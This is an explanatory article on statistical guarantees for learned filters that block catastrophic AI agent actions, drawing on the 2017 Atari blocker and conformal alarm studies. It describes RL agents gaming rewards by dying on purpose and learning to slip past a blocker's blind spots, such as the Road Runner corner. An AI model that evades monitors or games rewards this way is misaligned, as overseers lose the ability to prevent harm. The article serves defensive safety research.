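# Distribution-free guarantees for learned filters that block catastrophic agent actions

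## What it means to guarantee a blocker's miss rate

A blocker is a learned filter that inspects each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a folder, sending a payment or moving the paddle in a video game, and either allows it or stops it before it runs. A developer who relies on a blocker will want to know how often it lets a catastrophic action through. Distribution-free statistical methods can put an upper bound on such an error rate using a limited number of labelled examples, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. Statisticians developed these methods for prediction tasks such as labelling images, where examples are plentiful and the labels do not affect the images. With agents, examples are scarcer, and the blocker's decisions can affect which actions the agent proposes next.

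The term "blocker" comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). A person watched a game-playing agent and intercepted its dangerous moves, and a classifier, the Blocker, was then trained to imitate the person and take over. The paper defines catastrophic actions as those the overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and lets the overseer decide which actions qualify. For example, an overseer could tolerate a self-driving car that drives slowly while it learns, but not one that hits a pedestrian. Since each overseer decides this separately, a bound on one blocker's miss rate holds only for the definition of catastrophe used for that blocker.

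The filter usually gives each action a single score, which is higher the more dangerous the action looks. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter stops every action that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold makes the filter more cautious. The statistical methods only choose the threshold and don't change the model that produces the scores.

### One filter, several error rates

A blocker errs when it allows a catastrophic action (a miss) or stops a harmless one (a false alarm). The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of catastrophic actions that it allows. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Most confusion about what a guarantee covers comes from mixing up the denominators of these two rates.

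Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are catastrophic. The base rate, the share of proposed actions that are catastrophic, is 10 in 100,000. The blocker stops eight of the catastrophic actions and allows two, and it also stops 100 of the 99,990 harmless actions. The table compares this blocker with two filters that take no skill to build.

| | The blocker | Allow everything | Block everything |
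|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Executed-harm rate | 2 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The executed-harm rate is the share of all proposed actions that are both catastrophic and allowed. It equals the base rate times the miss rate. Someone budgeting for damage needs this rate to work out how many catastrophes to expect, which is two a month at the present volume and twenty if the agent proposes a million actions. Whether two is tolerable depends on what they are. The engineer who built the filter will look instead at the 20% miss rate, which means that the filter allows one in five catastrophic actions. The filter's near-perfect accuracy is not evidence that it works, because allowing every action would be even more accurate.

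The executed-harm rate can also make a filter look better than it is. An agent that rarely proposes catastrophic actions can meet a ceiling of one executed catastrophe per 10,000 proposed actions without any filter. The rate also depends on how often the agent proposes catastrophic actions. If an update or a hostile web page leads the agent to propose 1,000 of them in a month instead of 10, a filter with a 20% miss rate lets through 200 instead of 2. Such a change invalidates a bound on the executed-harm rate, but a bound on the miss rate still holds if the filter can detect the new catastrophic actions as well as the old ones.

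### What calibration data have to be like

To choose the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set, meaning labelled examples not used to train the filter. The filter may have overfitted to its training examples, so only examples it wasn't trained on reliably show how it scores new cases.

The calibration examples must also be related to the cases that come later. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, describe one person who writes each observation on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to someone else. If the observations are exchangeable, the second person can read every tile and still have no information about which observation came last.

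Exchangeability is a little weaker than requiring independent draws from one fixed source. Suppose you pick at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, then toss the chosen coin twice. The first result is strong evidence about the second, so the tosses are not independent. But heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads (9% each), so they are exchangeable.

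Exchangeability holds for a blocker when, for example, a developer gathers catastrophic actions that one unchanged agent proposed on many unrelated tasks, shuffles them, calibrates on half and tests on the other half. The shuffle alone guarantees that any test action could equally well have landed in the calibration half. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a case where exchangeability fails, involving a system that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its developers calibrate it on a set that is half infants and half adults, then use it where only 5% of patients are infants. A new scan is far more likely to show an adult than a scan from the calibration set is, so the guarantee no longer holds.

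A method is distribution-free if its guarantee is valid for any distribution of the data, as long as the sampling assumption holds. The scores can be skewed, lumpy or badly scaled. Much can still go wrong with the data, as the MRI example shows, although the term may suggest otherwise.

Even when the data are exchangeable, the developer must still choose which errors the guarantee counts. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method that is always right about A and always wrong about B still meets a 90% guarantee. Catastrophic actions are a far smaller group than B, so a filter that is right about 99% of all actions may be wrong about every catastrophic one. Label-conditional calibration addresses this by choosing the threshold from catastrophic examples alone, so that the bound applies to the miss rate. In a medical example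 from Angelopoulos and Bates, a classifier has to meet a 95% guarantee separately for patients who have cancer and for those who do not.

The remedy leaves the developer in the running example with only ten calibration examples after a month of 100,000 actions. A low overall miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for a rare kind of catastrophe. If nine in ten catastrophic actions are file deletions and the rest are password leaks, a filter that catches every deletion and no leak has a miss rate of 10%. A developer can calibrate separately for each kind of catastrophe, but this leaves even fewer examples for each. A guarantee that holds for every individual input is impossible in general without further assumptions.

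### An average over calibration sets, or a bound for one

Suppose the developer has ten catastrophic examples and wants a miss rate of at most 10%. Standard conformal calibration sets the threshold at the lowest of the ten scores. The chance that the next catastrophic action scores below it is then at most 1 in 11, about 9%, because each of the eleven is equally likely to have the lowest score. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it bounds the probability of a miss averaged over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case.

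The developer, however, has drawn only one calibration set. If its ten examples happened to be unusually blatant, the threshold is too high and the blocker's true miss rate is above 9% for as long as it runs with that threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula, due to the statistician Vladimir Vovk, for how much the true miss rate varies between calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, the true rate is typically between 8% and 12%. With ten examples, it varies much more, and about 11% of calibration sets leave a true miss rate above 20%.

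A high-confidence guarantee bounds the true error rate for all but a stated fraction of calibration sets, such as 5%. For the ten examples and the threshold just described, that bound is 26%. The same filter and threshold therefore have a bound of 9% under one kind of guarantee and 26% under the other, and both are correct. High-confidence bounds usually assume independent draws, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

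The appropriate kind of guarantee depends on who is relying on it. A company that recalibrates hundreds of blockers for hundreds of customers can reasonably care about the average. A hospital or a bank that installs one blocker and keeps it seems to need the high-confidence guarantee. Shafer and Vovk acknowledge the general limitation that a 95% guarantee is a property of the procedure. Before any data arrive, it would be safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 on the outcome, but someone who has seen the particular calibration set may want to withdraw the offer.

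In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang compare the two kinds of bound for agents built on large language models. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on 1,200 programming problems and found 14.2% of its outputs unsafe, counting code that failed to compile as unsafe. Their high-confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for averages, was 17.1%, and their conformal certificate was 15.4%. The Hoeffding figure is a ceiling on the agent's overall unsafe rate, while the conformal figure, as they define it, is a ceiling on the risk score of the next single output. The two therefore can't be compared for tightness, though Zhang and Kang call the conformal bound tighter. If every output scores 0 or 1 and about 14% score 1, a 95% ceiling on the next score can only be 1, so the reported 15.4% does not seem to follow from the formula as printed. Neither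 figure is a miss rate, because the experiment measures the agent's own unsafe outputs and involves no blocker.

### Where the three methods come from

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability the user picks, say 90%, for any model and any exchangeable data. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999. In a blocker, it sets the threshold so that the probability that a new catastrophic action scores below it, and is therefore missed, is at most a limit the user picks.

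Conformal risk control limits the average of any bounded loss that cannot rise as the system becomes more cautious, whereas conformal prediction limits the probability that a set misses the answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control*, with the false negative rate as a leading example. They used 1,000 images to calibrate a system that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target miss rate of 10%. The share of polyp pixels it missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The guarantee is marginal, like that of conformal prediction.

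Selective classification lets a system decline to decide a case and pass it on, usually to a person. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) worked out how a machine reading badly printed characters should minimise its errors for a given rejection rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the name "selective classification" and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in general. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) then gave a guarantee for neural networks. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, the network decided almost 60% of cases, and with 99.9% confidence, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses in at most 2% of the cases it decided.

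Selective classification uses two measures. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system decides itself, and the share decided (called coverage in that literature) is the fraction of all cases that it decides. Selective risk is easy to mistake for a miss rate. Suppose the blocker in the running example refers 1,000 doubtful actions to a person, including eight of the catastrophic ones, and allows the other 99,000. Its selective risk is 2 in 99,000, or about 0.002%, yet it has let through a fifth of the catastrophic actions. When catastrophic actions are this rare, a bound on selective risk is nearly as uninformative as accuracy, unless the developer computes it among catastrophic actions alone.

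### Blocking everything always passes

A rule that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, so it satisfies any bound on the miss rate without needing data or a model. El-Yaniv and Wiener similarly observe that a classifier that rejects every input trivially achieves zero risk.

The conformal methods depend on this fact. Conformal risk control assumes that "the most conservative action always meets the target" (*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, 2026). When the calibration data cannot support the target at any other setting, the algorithm of Angelopoulos and colleagues returns the most cautious one. Ten catastrophic examples cannot support a target below 1 in 11 at any other setting, however good the scores are. A developer who has ten and asks for a miss rate of at most 5% therefore gets a blocker that stops everything, with a valid guarantee.

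A guarantee is vacuous if only a useless rule can meet it. More often in practice, meeting the bound makes a filter less useful to some degree. If a filter's scores are random noise, conformal calibration still works, but to catch 90% of catastrophic actions the filter has to stop about 90% of all actions, including some 90,000 harmless ones in the running example. The 10% bound on the miss rate holds, but the agent can no longer do its job. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) likewise puts no condition on the quality of the model, because a poor model still yields a valid prediction set, although one that is very large, possibly infinite. Statisticians in this field separate validity, which is whether the bound holds, from efficiency, which is whether the result is narrow enough to use. Calibration ensures only validity, so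 efficiency has to come from the model.

A miss-rate guarantee means little without the false-alarm rate, which is easier to measure because harmless actions are plentiful. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the work. A hundred needless stops a month may take a reviewer an afternoon to handle, but an agent that loses half its legitimate actions will probably be switched off or, worse, left running with the blocker disabled. Saunders and colleagues suggested starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent could learn its task.

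The same mathematics can bound the false alarm rate without bounding the miss rate. Angelopoulos and Bates calibrate a detector of toxic online comments on harmless comments only, so that it is guaranteed to flag at most 10% of harmless comments. The detector catches 70% of the toxic comments, but the 30% miss rate is only a measurement on one dataset. A developer could truthfully say that this detector has "a 10% error guarantee", but a reader who took the 10% for a miss rate would underestimate the measured rate by a factor of three.

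### Three questions for any guarantee

A published guarantee for an agent's blocker, whether the agent plays an Atari game or operates a phone, invites three questions.

A guarantee for a blocker may bound the miss rate, the executed-harm rate, the selective risk or the false-alarm rate, and the bound may be marginal or high-confidence. A bound per action can be weak protection over a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of actions an agent takes on one task. If an agent attempts three catastrophic actions during one task and the blocker misses each independently with a probability of 20%, at least one gets through about 49% of the time.

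A blocker's miss rate can be estimated only from catastrophic examples. The running example has ten of them, and its 99,990 harmless actions don't help. The blocker missed two of the ten, which gives an estimate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 2.5% to 56%.

The calibration data may no longer resemble what the agent does. Saunders and colleagues warned that a blocker's task differs from ordinary classification because the mix of situations and actions shifts as the agent learns. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) trace the change in risk to the agent's own change of policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. An agent may also try another route after a block, and developers replace the underlying model every few months. The old calibration set reflects none of these changes. To check whether it is still representative,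 someone has to collect and label new catastrophic actions from the current agent. If the base rate has not changed, another 100,000 proposed actions will include about ten catastrophic ones.

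## The Atari blocker that stopped working as its agent learned

The first learned blocker had this problem in 2017. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a video game without causing any catastrophes. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards and penalties, can't achieve this alone, because the agent has to take a bad action to learn that it is bad.

So for about four and a half hours, Saunders or his co-author Girish Sastry watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. They either let each proposed action run or replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for every action they blocked. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk about the work, Evans said this produced 10,000 to 20,000 frames, each labeled by whether the person had intervened.

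The team then paused the game and trained an image classifier to predict the interventions. They set its threshold low to try to catch every catastrophe, and accepted the false alarms this caused. Once the classifier did well on recorded frames held back from training, it replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In all three games, a different action at the last moment could still prevent that outcome, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

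| | Pong | Space Invaders | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent loses a life on Level 1 |
| Substitute for a blocked action | Move up | The same action without firing | The agent chooses again |
| Catastrophes without oversight | More than 10,000 | More than 10,000 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) |
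| Catastrophes with the final blocker | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 per frame |

The Road Runner agent always needed at least one permitted action, so the blocker never stopped the one it scored as least dangerous. It therefore couldn't block everything, as the conformal methods do when the data can't support a target. If the blocker gave a fatal move the lowest score, the agent could take that move at any threshold.

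### Two clean records and one failure

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders learned to play well and caused no catastrophes. Penalties without blocking were much less effective. Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them, and the catastrophe rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the games.

In Pong, the researchers traced the agent's continued attempts at catastrophe to forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer has the experiences that taught it to do so, and further training can undo the lesson. Even after the blocked agent had mastered the game, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, and the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts ceased only when the researchers both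 stopped the learning and made the agent always take its top-ranked action, so the blocker had to stay in place while the agent kept learning.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. It stopped every catastrophic action proposed by agents with other network designs, by one with a different learning algorithm, and by a "catastrophe loving" agent that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. That last agent proposed catastrophic actions far more often than the novice had.

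The catastrophe in Pong was very simple, though, since the danger depends on the move and the paddle's distance from the zone. Evans reported that the classifier correctly blocked downward moves even at distances that never occurred in its training frames. It also blocked some harmless moves, so the agent lost a few points. The catastrophe-loving agent had learned to seek the zone, not to get past the blocker. I expect an agent that learns to get past the blocker to be a harder test, and this happened by accident in Road Runner.

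In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Agents often discover that dying at a particular moment sends them back to repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than they would on the unfamiliar Level 2. The first version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, and the death rate stayed very low for about 16 million frames, apart from a few spikes. Then the agent found another form, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier did not detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

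The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but it still amounts to 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

These are all executed-harm rates. The miss rate can't be calculated from deaths alone, because blocking and penalties change how often an agent attempts fatal moves. A fiftyfold reduction would imply a miss rate of 2% only if the agent attempted them as often as an unsupervised one.

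### Why the first hours could not predict the failure

The team tested the blocker on frames from the same few hours that had supplied its training data, when the agent was still a beginner. The agent seems not to have died in the top corner during that period, so labelling ten times as many of those frames would have given a more precise estimate of how well the blocker handled a beginner's play, but not of how well it would handle the agent's later play.

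A conformal guarantee would have had the same weakness. Suppose 120 catastrophic frames from the first hours had formed a separate calibration set, with the threshold at their lowest score. The chance of missing the next catastrophe would then have been at most 1 in 121, if it was exchangeable with those 120. But the agent kept learning, so a catastrophe it proposed 16 million frames later was not exchangeable with them. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so the 120 frames may represent far fewer separate incidents.

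Learning also pushes the agent towards the blocker's mistakes. For example, a beginner might propose 1,000 fatal moves of many kinds, of which the blocker stops 999. The measured miss rate of 0.1% is correct for that agent. But each of the 999 blocked moves brings a penalty, and the one that gets through brings extra points. As training continues, the agent makes the penalised moves less often and the rewarded one more often, until nearly all its fatal moves are of the kind the blocker misses. The miss rate then approaches 100%, although the classifier and its threshold haven't changed. In Pong, by contrast, entering the forbidden zone earned nothing extra, so the agent would not have been rewarded in this way for finding a gap in the blocker.

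The wrong labels probably also made tests on held-out frames less reliable. Those frames came from the same record and probably contained the same kinds of mistake, so a classifier that reproduced an overseer's mistake would be scored as correct. An error bound computed from such frames limits only how often the classifier disagrees with the labels, and deaths can exceed it. Since correcting the labels helped so much, changes in the agent's behaviour may not have been the only cause of the failure.

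Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues repeated the scheme in small grid worlds in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), and also found that blockers that did well in held-out tests let catastrophes through. In one grid world, the agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. A blocker trained on 1,000 steps of human oversight missed 4% of catastrophic actions in the held-out test, yet the agent still had 157 catastrophes, compared with 188 without a blocker. A second agent planned ahead with a learned model of its surroundings. The blocker trained on its behaviour missed no catastrophic actions in the held-out test, but the agent still had 22 catastrophes, compared with 100 without a blocker.

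At a miss rate of 4%, the agent would have to attempt about 3,900 catastrophic actions for 157 to get through, and at a miss rate of zero, none would. The test sets may have been too small to reveal the misses, or the agents may have reached situations that the first 1,000 steps hadn't covered. We can't tell which from the published figures.

The Atari result is old, and its networks were tiny by current standards. The Pong classifier had two image-processing layers with four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units, and the Road Runner classifier was only somewhat larger. A modern vision model might well recognise a coyote in any corner of the screen, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a blocker built today would miss. But the problem with evidence from the first hours doesn't depend on the size of the network.

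### A safer agent leaves fewer examples

The obvious response is to keep a person labelling for longer. Saunders and colleagues worked out what that would cost:

labelling time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and 120 catastrophes were enough to train the classifier. The total human time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

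After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to keep the paddle out of the forbidden zone, and the number of frames per attempt had risen from 166 to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already behaved this well would have taken 110 days of continuous labelling. Draft text in the slides by Evans gives a figure nearer 10,000 frames per attempt, which would mean 11 days.

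Other games would take a person even longer to watch. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall from ledges in many of the rooms. An agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch every frame.

The formula also applies to calibration, because someone has to look through the harmless frames to find each catastrophic example that a guarantee needs. In the first hours of Pong, 20,000 frames contained about 120 attempted catastrophes. The same number of frames from the trained agent would contain 0.2 on average, so a person who labelled them all would most likely find no attempted catastrophes to test the blocker on. As Saunders and colleagues noted, agents that learn faster make this worse because they stop attempting catastrophes sooner.

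An agent that seems safe still needs a blocker because its behaviour can change. The Road Runner agent caused few deaths until it found the corner. By the time an agent's behaviour changes, the blocker's most recent test may be very old.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how scarce failures can become. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and after 300,000 training episodes it fell in only about one episode in 110,000. Finding a single failure by random testing could therefore take roughly a third as many episodes as training did.

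To solve this, they trained a network to predict which starting positions were risky, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent that fell more often. Testing the final agent from those positions found a failure after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. To estimate the overall failure rate, they gave each failure less weight the more they had favoured its starting position. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the network predicts risk poorly, provided that no starting position is ruled out.

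The speed-up depends on old and new agents failing in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient when the failures are unrelated. Road Runner looks like such a case, because the agent later died in a different way than it had early on. Their method also requires that the tester can choose the starting position and let the agent fail.

### Getting examples without waiting for them

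Saunders's team had already needed a shortcut in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had received no penalties, and rarely moved under the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that getting examples from there would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right of the screen.

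Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, did something similar on simulated control tasks, where labelling took three to five hours per task. They sometimes started the agent beside an obstacle, and they withheld the penalty for collisions so that the agent would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon. Both changes alter the mix of catastrophes, which is fine for training, but a miss rate measured on the altered mix may differ from the miss rate in ordinary play.

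Another option is to have people rate simulated dangers. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had contractors carefully explore a three-dimensional world for 160 person-hours, then trained a neural network on the recordings to simulate that world. People spent another 10 person-hours rating simulated episodes, including ones in which the agent approached a cliff edge. The resulting agent had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than an ordinary one, and most of the remaining events were the contractors' own slips. The ratings trained the agent itself to avoid danger, rather than a separate blocker. Simulated dangers could also train a blocker, but calibrating it on them would require the simulator to produce dangers in the same proportions as the real agent.

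People can also try to defeat the filter directly. *Trial without Error* involved no deliberate attack of this kind, but *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an attack on a filter meant to stop a language model from writing about injuries. The researchers retrained the filter on the failures that contractors found. Finding a new failure then took the contractors 26 minutes instead of 13 with a search tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it. The filter became harder to fool, but these times can't be converted into a miss rate because nobody knows how a real agent's attempts would compare with the contractors'.

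### Blockers for an agent that keeps changing

Even a blocker that recognises every imminent catastrophe can act too late. Xu and colleagues tested the 2017 scheme on two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The scheme worked when the puck could stop at once, but failed when braking from full speed took about a dozen steps, because by the time it could detect danger in the next action, no action could prevent the catastrophe. Their own blocker simulates several steps ahead before allowing a move, and it came close to zero catastrophes on both versions.

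*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a filter replaces every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure, training stays safe whatever policy the agent learns. The proof requires no calibration set or exchangeability assumption, but the filter must be correct everywhere.

They tested two filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could come safely to rest. This filter had no violations. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of how safe the situation was, as a learned blocker does. It let some violations through, but fewer than either method without a filter. The first filter had an accurate simulator and a known safe state, and few agents outside robotics have either.

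Without those, someone has to keep supervising. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that handing over fully to the blocker might be impossible in many domains, because some situations arise only late in training. The person must then either watch throughout training or come back when something new appears, and the second option requires a reliable detector for new situations.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene++* that intervention rules fixed in advance become mismatched as a robot improves, so during the robot's training they also train the component that decides when to intervene. On five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, people had to intervene 0.77% of the time, compared with 54.03% under an earlier method that relied on a human operator. To keep its estimate of the robot's competence current, the system periodically withdraws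 its automated help and observes how the robot performs alone. That is sensible when the likely failures are minor, but the equivalent test for a catastrophe blocker would be to switch it off, which would risk the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

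## Driver alerts and robot grasping: conformal prediction on unsafe cases only

The Atari blocker failed at least partly because the agent kept changing after the researchers tested the filter. Conformal prediction is easier to apply where the danger stays much the same while the filter is in use. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried it in two such settings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. One system warns a driver that another road user is about to come too close, and the other warns warehouse staff that a robot arm will fail to pick up an object. Both systems only give warnings, but the statistics are the same as for a blocker, with an alert in place of a block and an unsafe case in place of a catastrophic action.

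Luo and colleagues can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% from only 30 recorded dangerous situations because their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the calibration sets they might have drawn. A perfect record on 30 cases is still weak evidence that a particular system's true miss rate is below 5%, since a system that misses 9% of dangerous situations would catch 30 in a row about one time in 17.

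### The threshold and its proof

Each system needs a score for how dangerous a situation looks. In the driving system, an existing program called Trajectron++ predicts where nearby road users will go, and the score rises as the predicted distance to the car shrinks. In the grasping system, a neural network estimates the probability that a grip will succeed, and a low probability gives a high danger score. The calibration then has four steps:

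1. Collect n unsafe cases that played no part in building the score.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k, the whole part of ε(n + 1), where ε is the target miss rate.
4. Sound an alert whenever a new case scores at or above the k-th smallest of these scores. If k is zero, always sound the alert.

With 30 unsafe cases and a 5% target, ε(n + 1) is 1.55, which rounds down to k = 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores. With 59 cases, ε(n + 1) is exactly 3, so the threshold is the third-lowest score.

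To prove that the system misses a new unsafe case with probability at most ε, assume the case is exchangeable with the n calibration cases. Rank all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest, breaking ties at random. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The system misses it only if its score is below the k-th smallest calibration score. Then at least n − k + 1 calibration scores are higher, so its rank is at most k. A rank of at most k has probability k/(n + 1), which is at most ε because k ≤ ε(n + 1).

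*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) uses exactly this rule for fire-detection cameras. Luo and colleagues round k up instead of down and compensate by lowering the target by 1/(n + 1). The two versions give the same threshold unless ε(n + 1) is a whole number. Then Luo and colleagues' threshold is one score lower, which makes it slightly more cautious.

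In step 3, k reaches 1 only if n + 1 is at least 1/ε, so a 5% target requires at least 19 unsafe cases, a 1% target 99 and a 0.1% target 999. With fewer, the alarm always sounds. Luo and colleagues recommend about 50% more than the minimum, or roughly 30 cases for a 5% target, to keep false alarms low.

A developer with too few unsafe cases can do a little better than a permanent alarm by sounding some alerts at random. With ten unsafe cases, using the lowest score as the alert threshold gives a miss rate of up to 1 in 11, or 9%. If the system also sounds the alert at random in 45% of all cases, the miss rate falls to 55% of 1 in 11, which is 5%, but the false-alarm rate is then at least 45%. Luo and colleagues prove that, with n unsafe cases and a target miss rate of ε, no rule that uses only the order of the scores can have a false-alarm rate below 1 − (n + 1)ε, which is 45% here. They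 conjecture that the limit holds for every rule. Random alerts would give little protection against an agent that can repeat an action after a block, because a low-scoring catastrophic action would soon get through.

The four steps don't use safe cases, so their number doesn't affect the bound. A developer can therefore seek out unsafe cases and let them fill most of the dataset. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by deleting safe examples until unsafe ones were over-represented. The unsafe cases must still be typical of those the system will meet later. For example, a driving dataset can over-represent near-collisions, but it must not over-represent daylight ones among them.

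Many robot monitors are instead calibrated on successful runs, which are much easier to get. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) both describe such monitors. Like the toxic-comment detector, these monitors have a bound on false alarms but not on misses.

The proof also doesn't depend on how good the score is, so a poor score causes more false alarms rather than more misses. It rates some unsafe cases as low as many safe ones, so a threshold low enough to catch those unsafe cases also flags the safe ones.

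### Results on roads, grippers and fires

For the driving tests, Luo and colleagues used two public collections of recorded traffic. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the collection from the ride-hailing company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Because trajectories from the same scene resemble one another, the researchers took one at random from each scene. They then shuffled the scenes, calibrated on one part, tested on another, and repeated this 100 times.

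The grasping test used simulated attempts to pick up synthetic objects from the Dex-Net 4.0 dataset, again with 100 random splits. Sandireddy's test used 4,306 photographs, two publicly available detectors and 200 random splits.

| | Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, nuScenes (50 to 70 unsafe cases) | 5% | Within 1 or 2 points of the target | Well below 1% |
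| Grasping | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Grasping | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Fire and smoke | 5% | 4.8% to 4.9% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| Fire and smoke | 1% | 0.9% to 1.0% | 6.7% to 21.9% |

On the Lyft recordings, with about 50 unsafe cases for calibration, the results were similar to those on nuScenes. The miss rates in every test were close to their targets, as the proof guarantees when the researchers shuffle the data themselves. The false-alarm rates are more informative, because no theorem guarantees them. In the grasping test, Luo and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the score. The miss rate stayed within its bound throughout, but the false-alarm rate rose, reaching 90% to 95% when the score was pure noise.

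The excellent nuScenes figures should be read with caution. Of the dataset's 105 calibration scenes, 50 to 70 are unsafe, or about half to two-thirds. At that frequency, "unsafe" must mean that another road user came fairly close, not that a crash was likely. A looser definition of danger supplies plenty of calibration cases, but the bound then covers ordinary close encounters, and the miss rate could be much higher for the few real emergencies among them. Unsafe cases are rarer in the Lyft data, where they make up 50 of roughly 2,400 calibration scenes, or about 2%.

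At the 5% target, the detectors missed about 8% to 9% of Sandireddy's images that showed smoke without flames. They met the target overall only because images with both smoke and flames were so easy to detect. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system most needs to catch the smoke-only images. Sandireddy plans to set a separate threshold for each category.

False alarms jump at the 1% target because the detector found nothing in some fire images, such as one of a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset, and gave them a score of zero. Missing only 1% of fires requires a threshold close to zero, and many harmless images of fog, clouds and wall lamps score above that. A better detector would help with this, but more calibration data wouldn't.

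Even so, calibrating the threshold was clearly better than picking a round number. At 0.5, a common default, one detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. A user without labelled images couldn't have known these miss rates.

All the tests of these systems used recorded or simulated data, so no one received an alert. A driver who comes to trust the alerts may look at the road less, which would change the mix of dangerous situations. Luo and colleagues leave this question to future work.

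### How unlucky a calibration set can be

With 30 unsafe cases and a 5% target, the expected miss rate is at most 1 in 31, or 3.2%, but the true rate for a particular set of 30 can be quite different. The threshold is the lowest of the 30 calibration scores, so the true miss rate exceeds 5% exactly when none of the 30 is among the lowest-scoring 5% of all unsafe cases. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the probability of this is 0.95 to the power 30, or about 0.21, so roughly one calibration set in five gives a system that exceeds its 5% target. By the same calculation, about 4% of calibration sets give a true miss rate above 10%.

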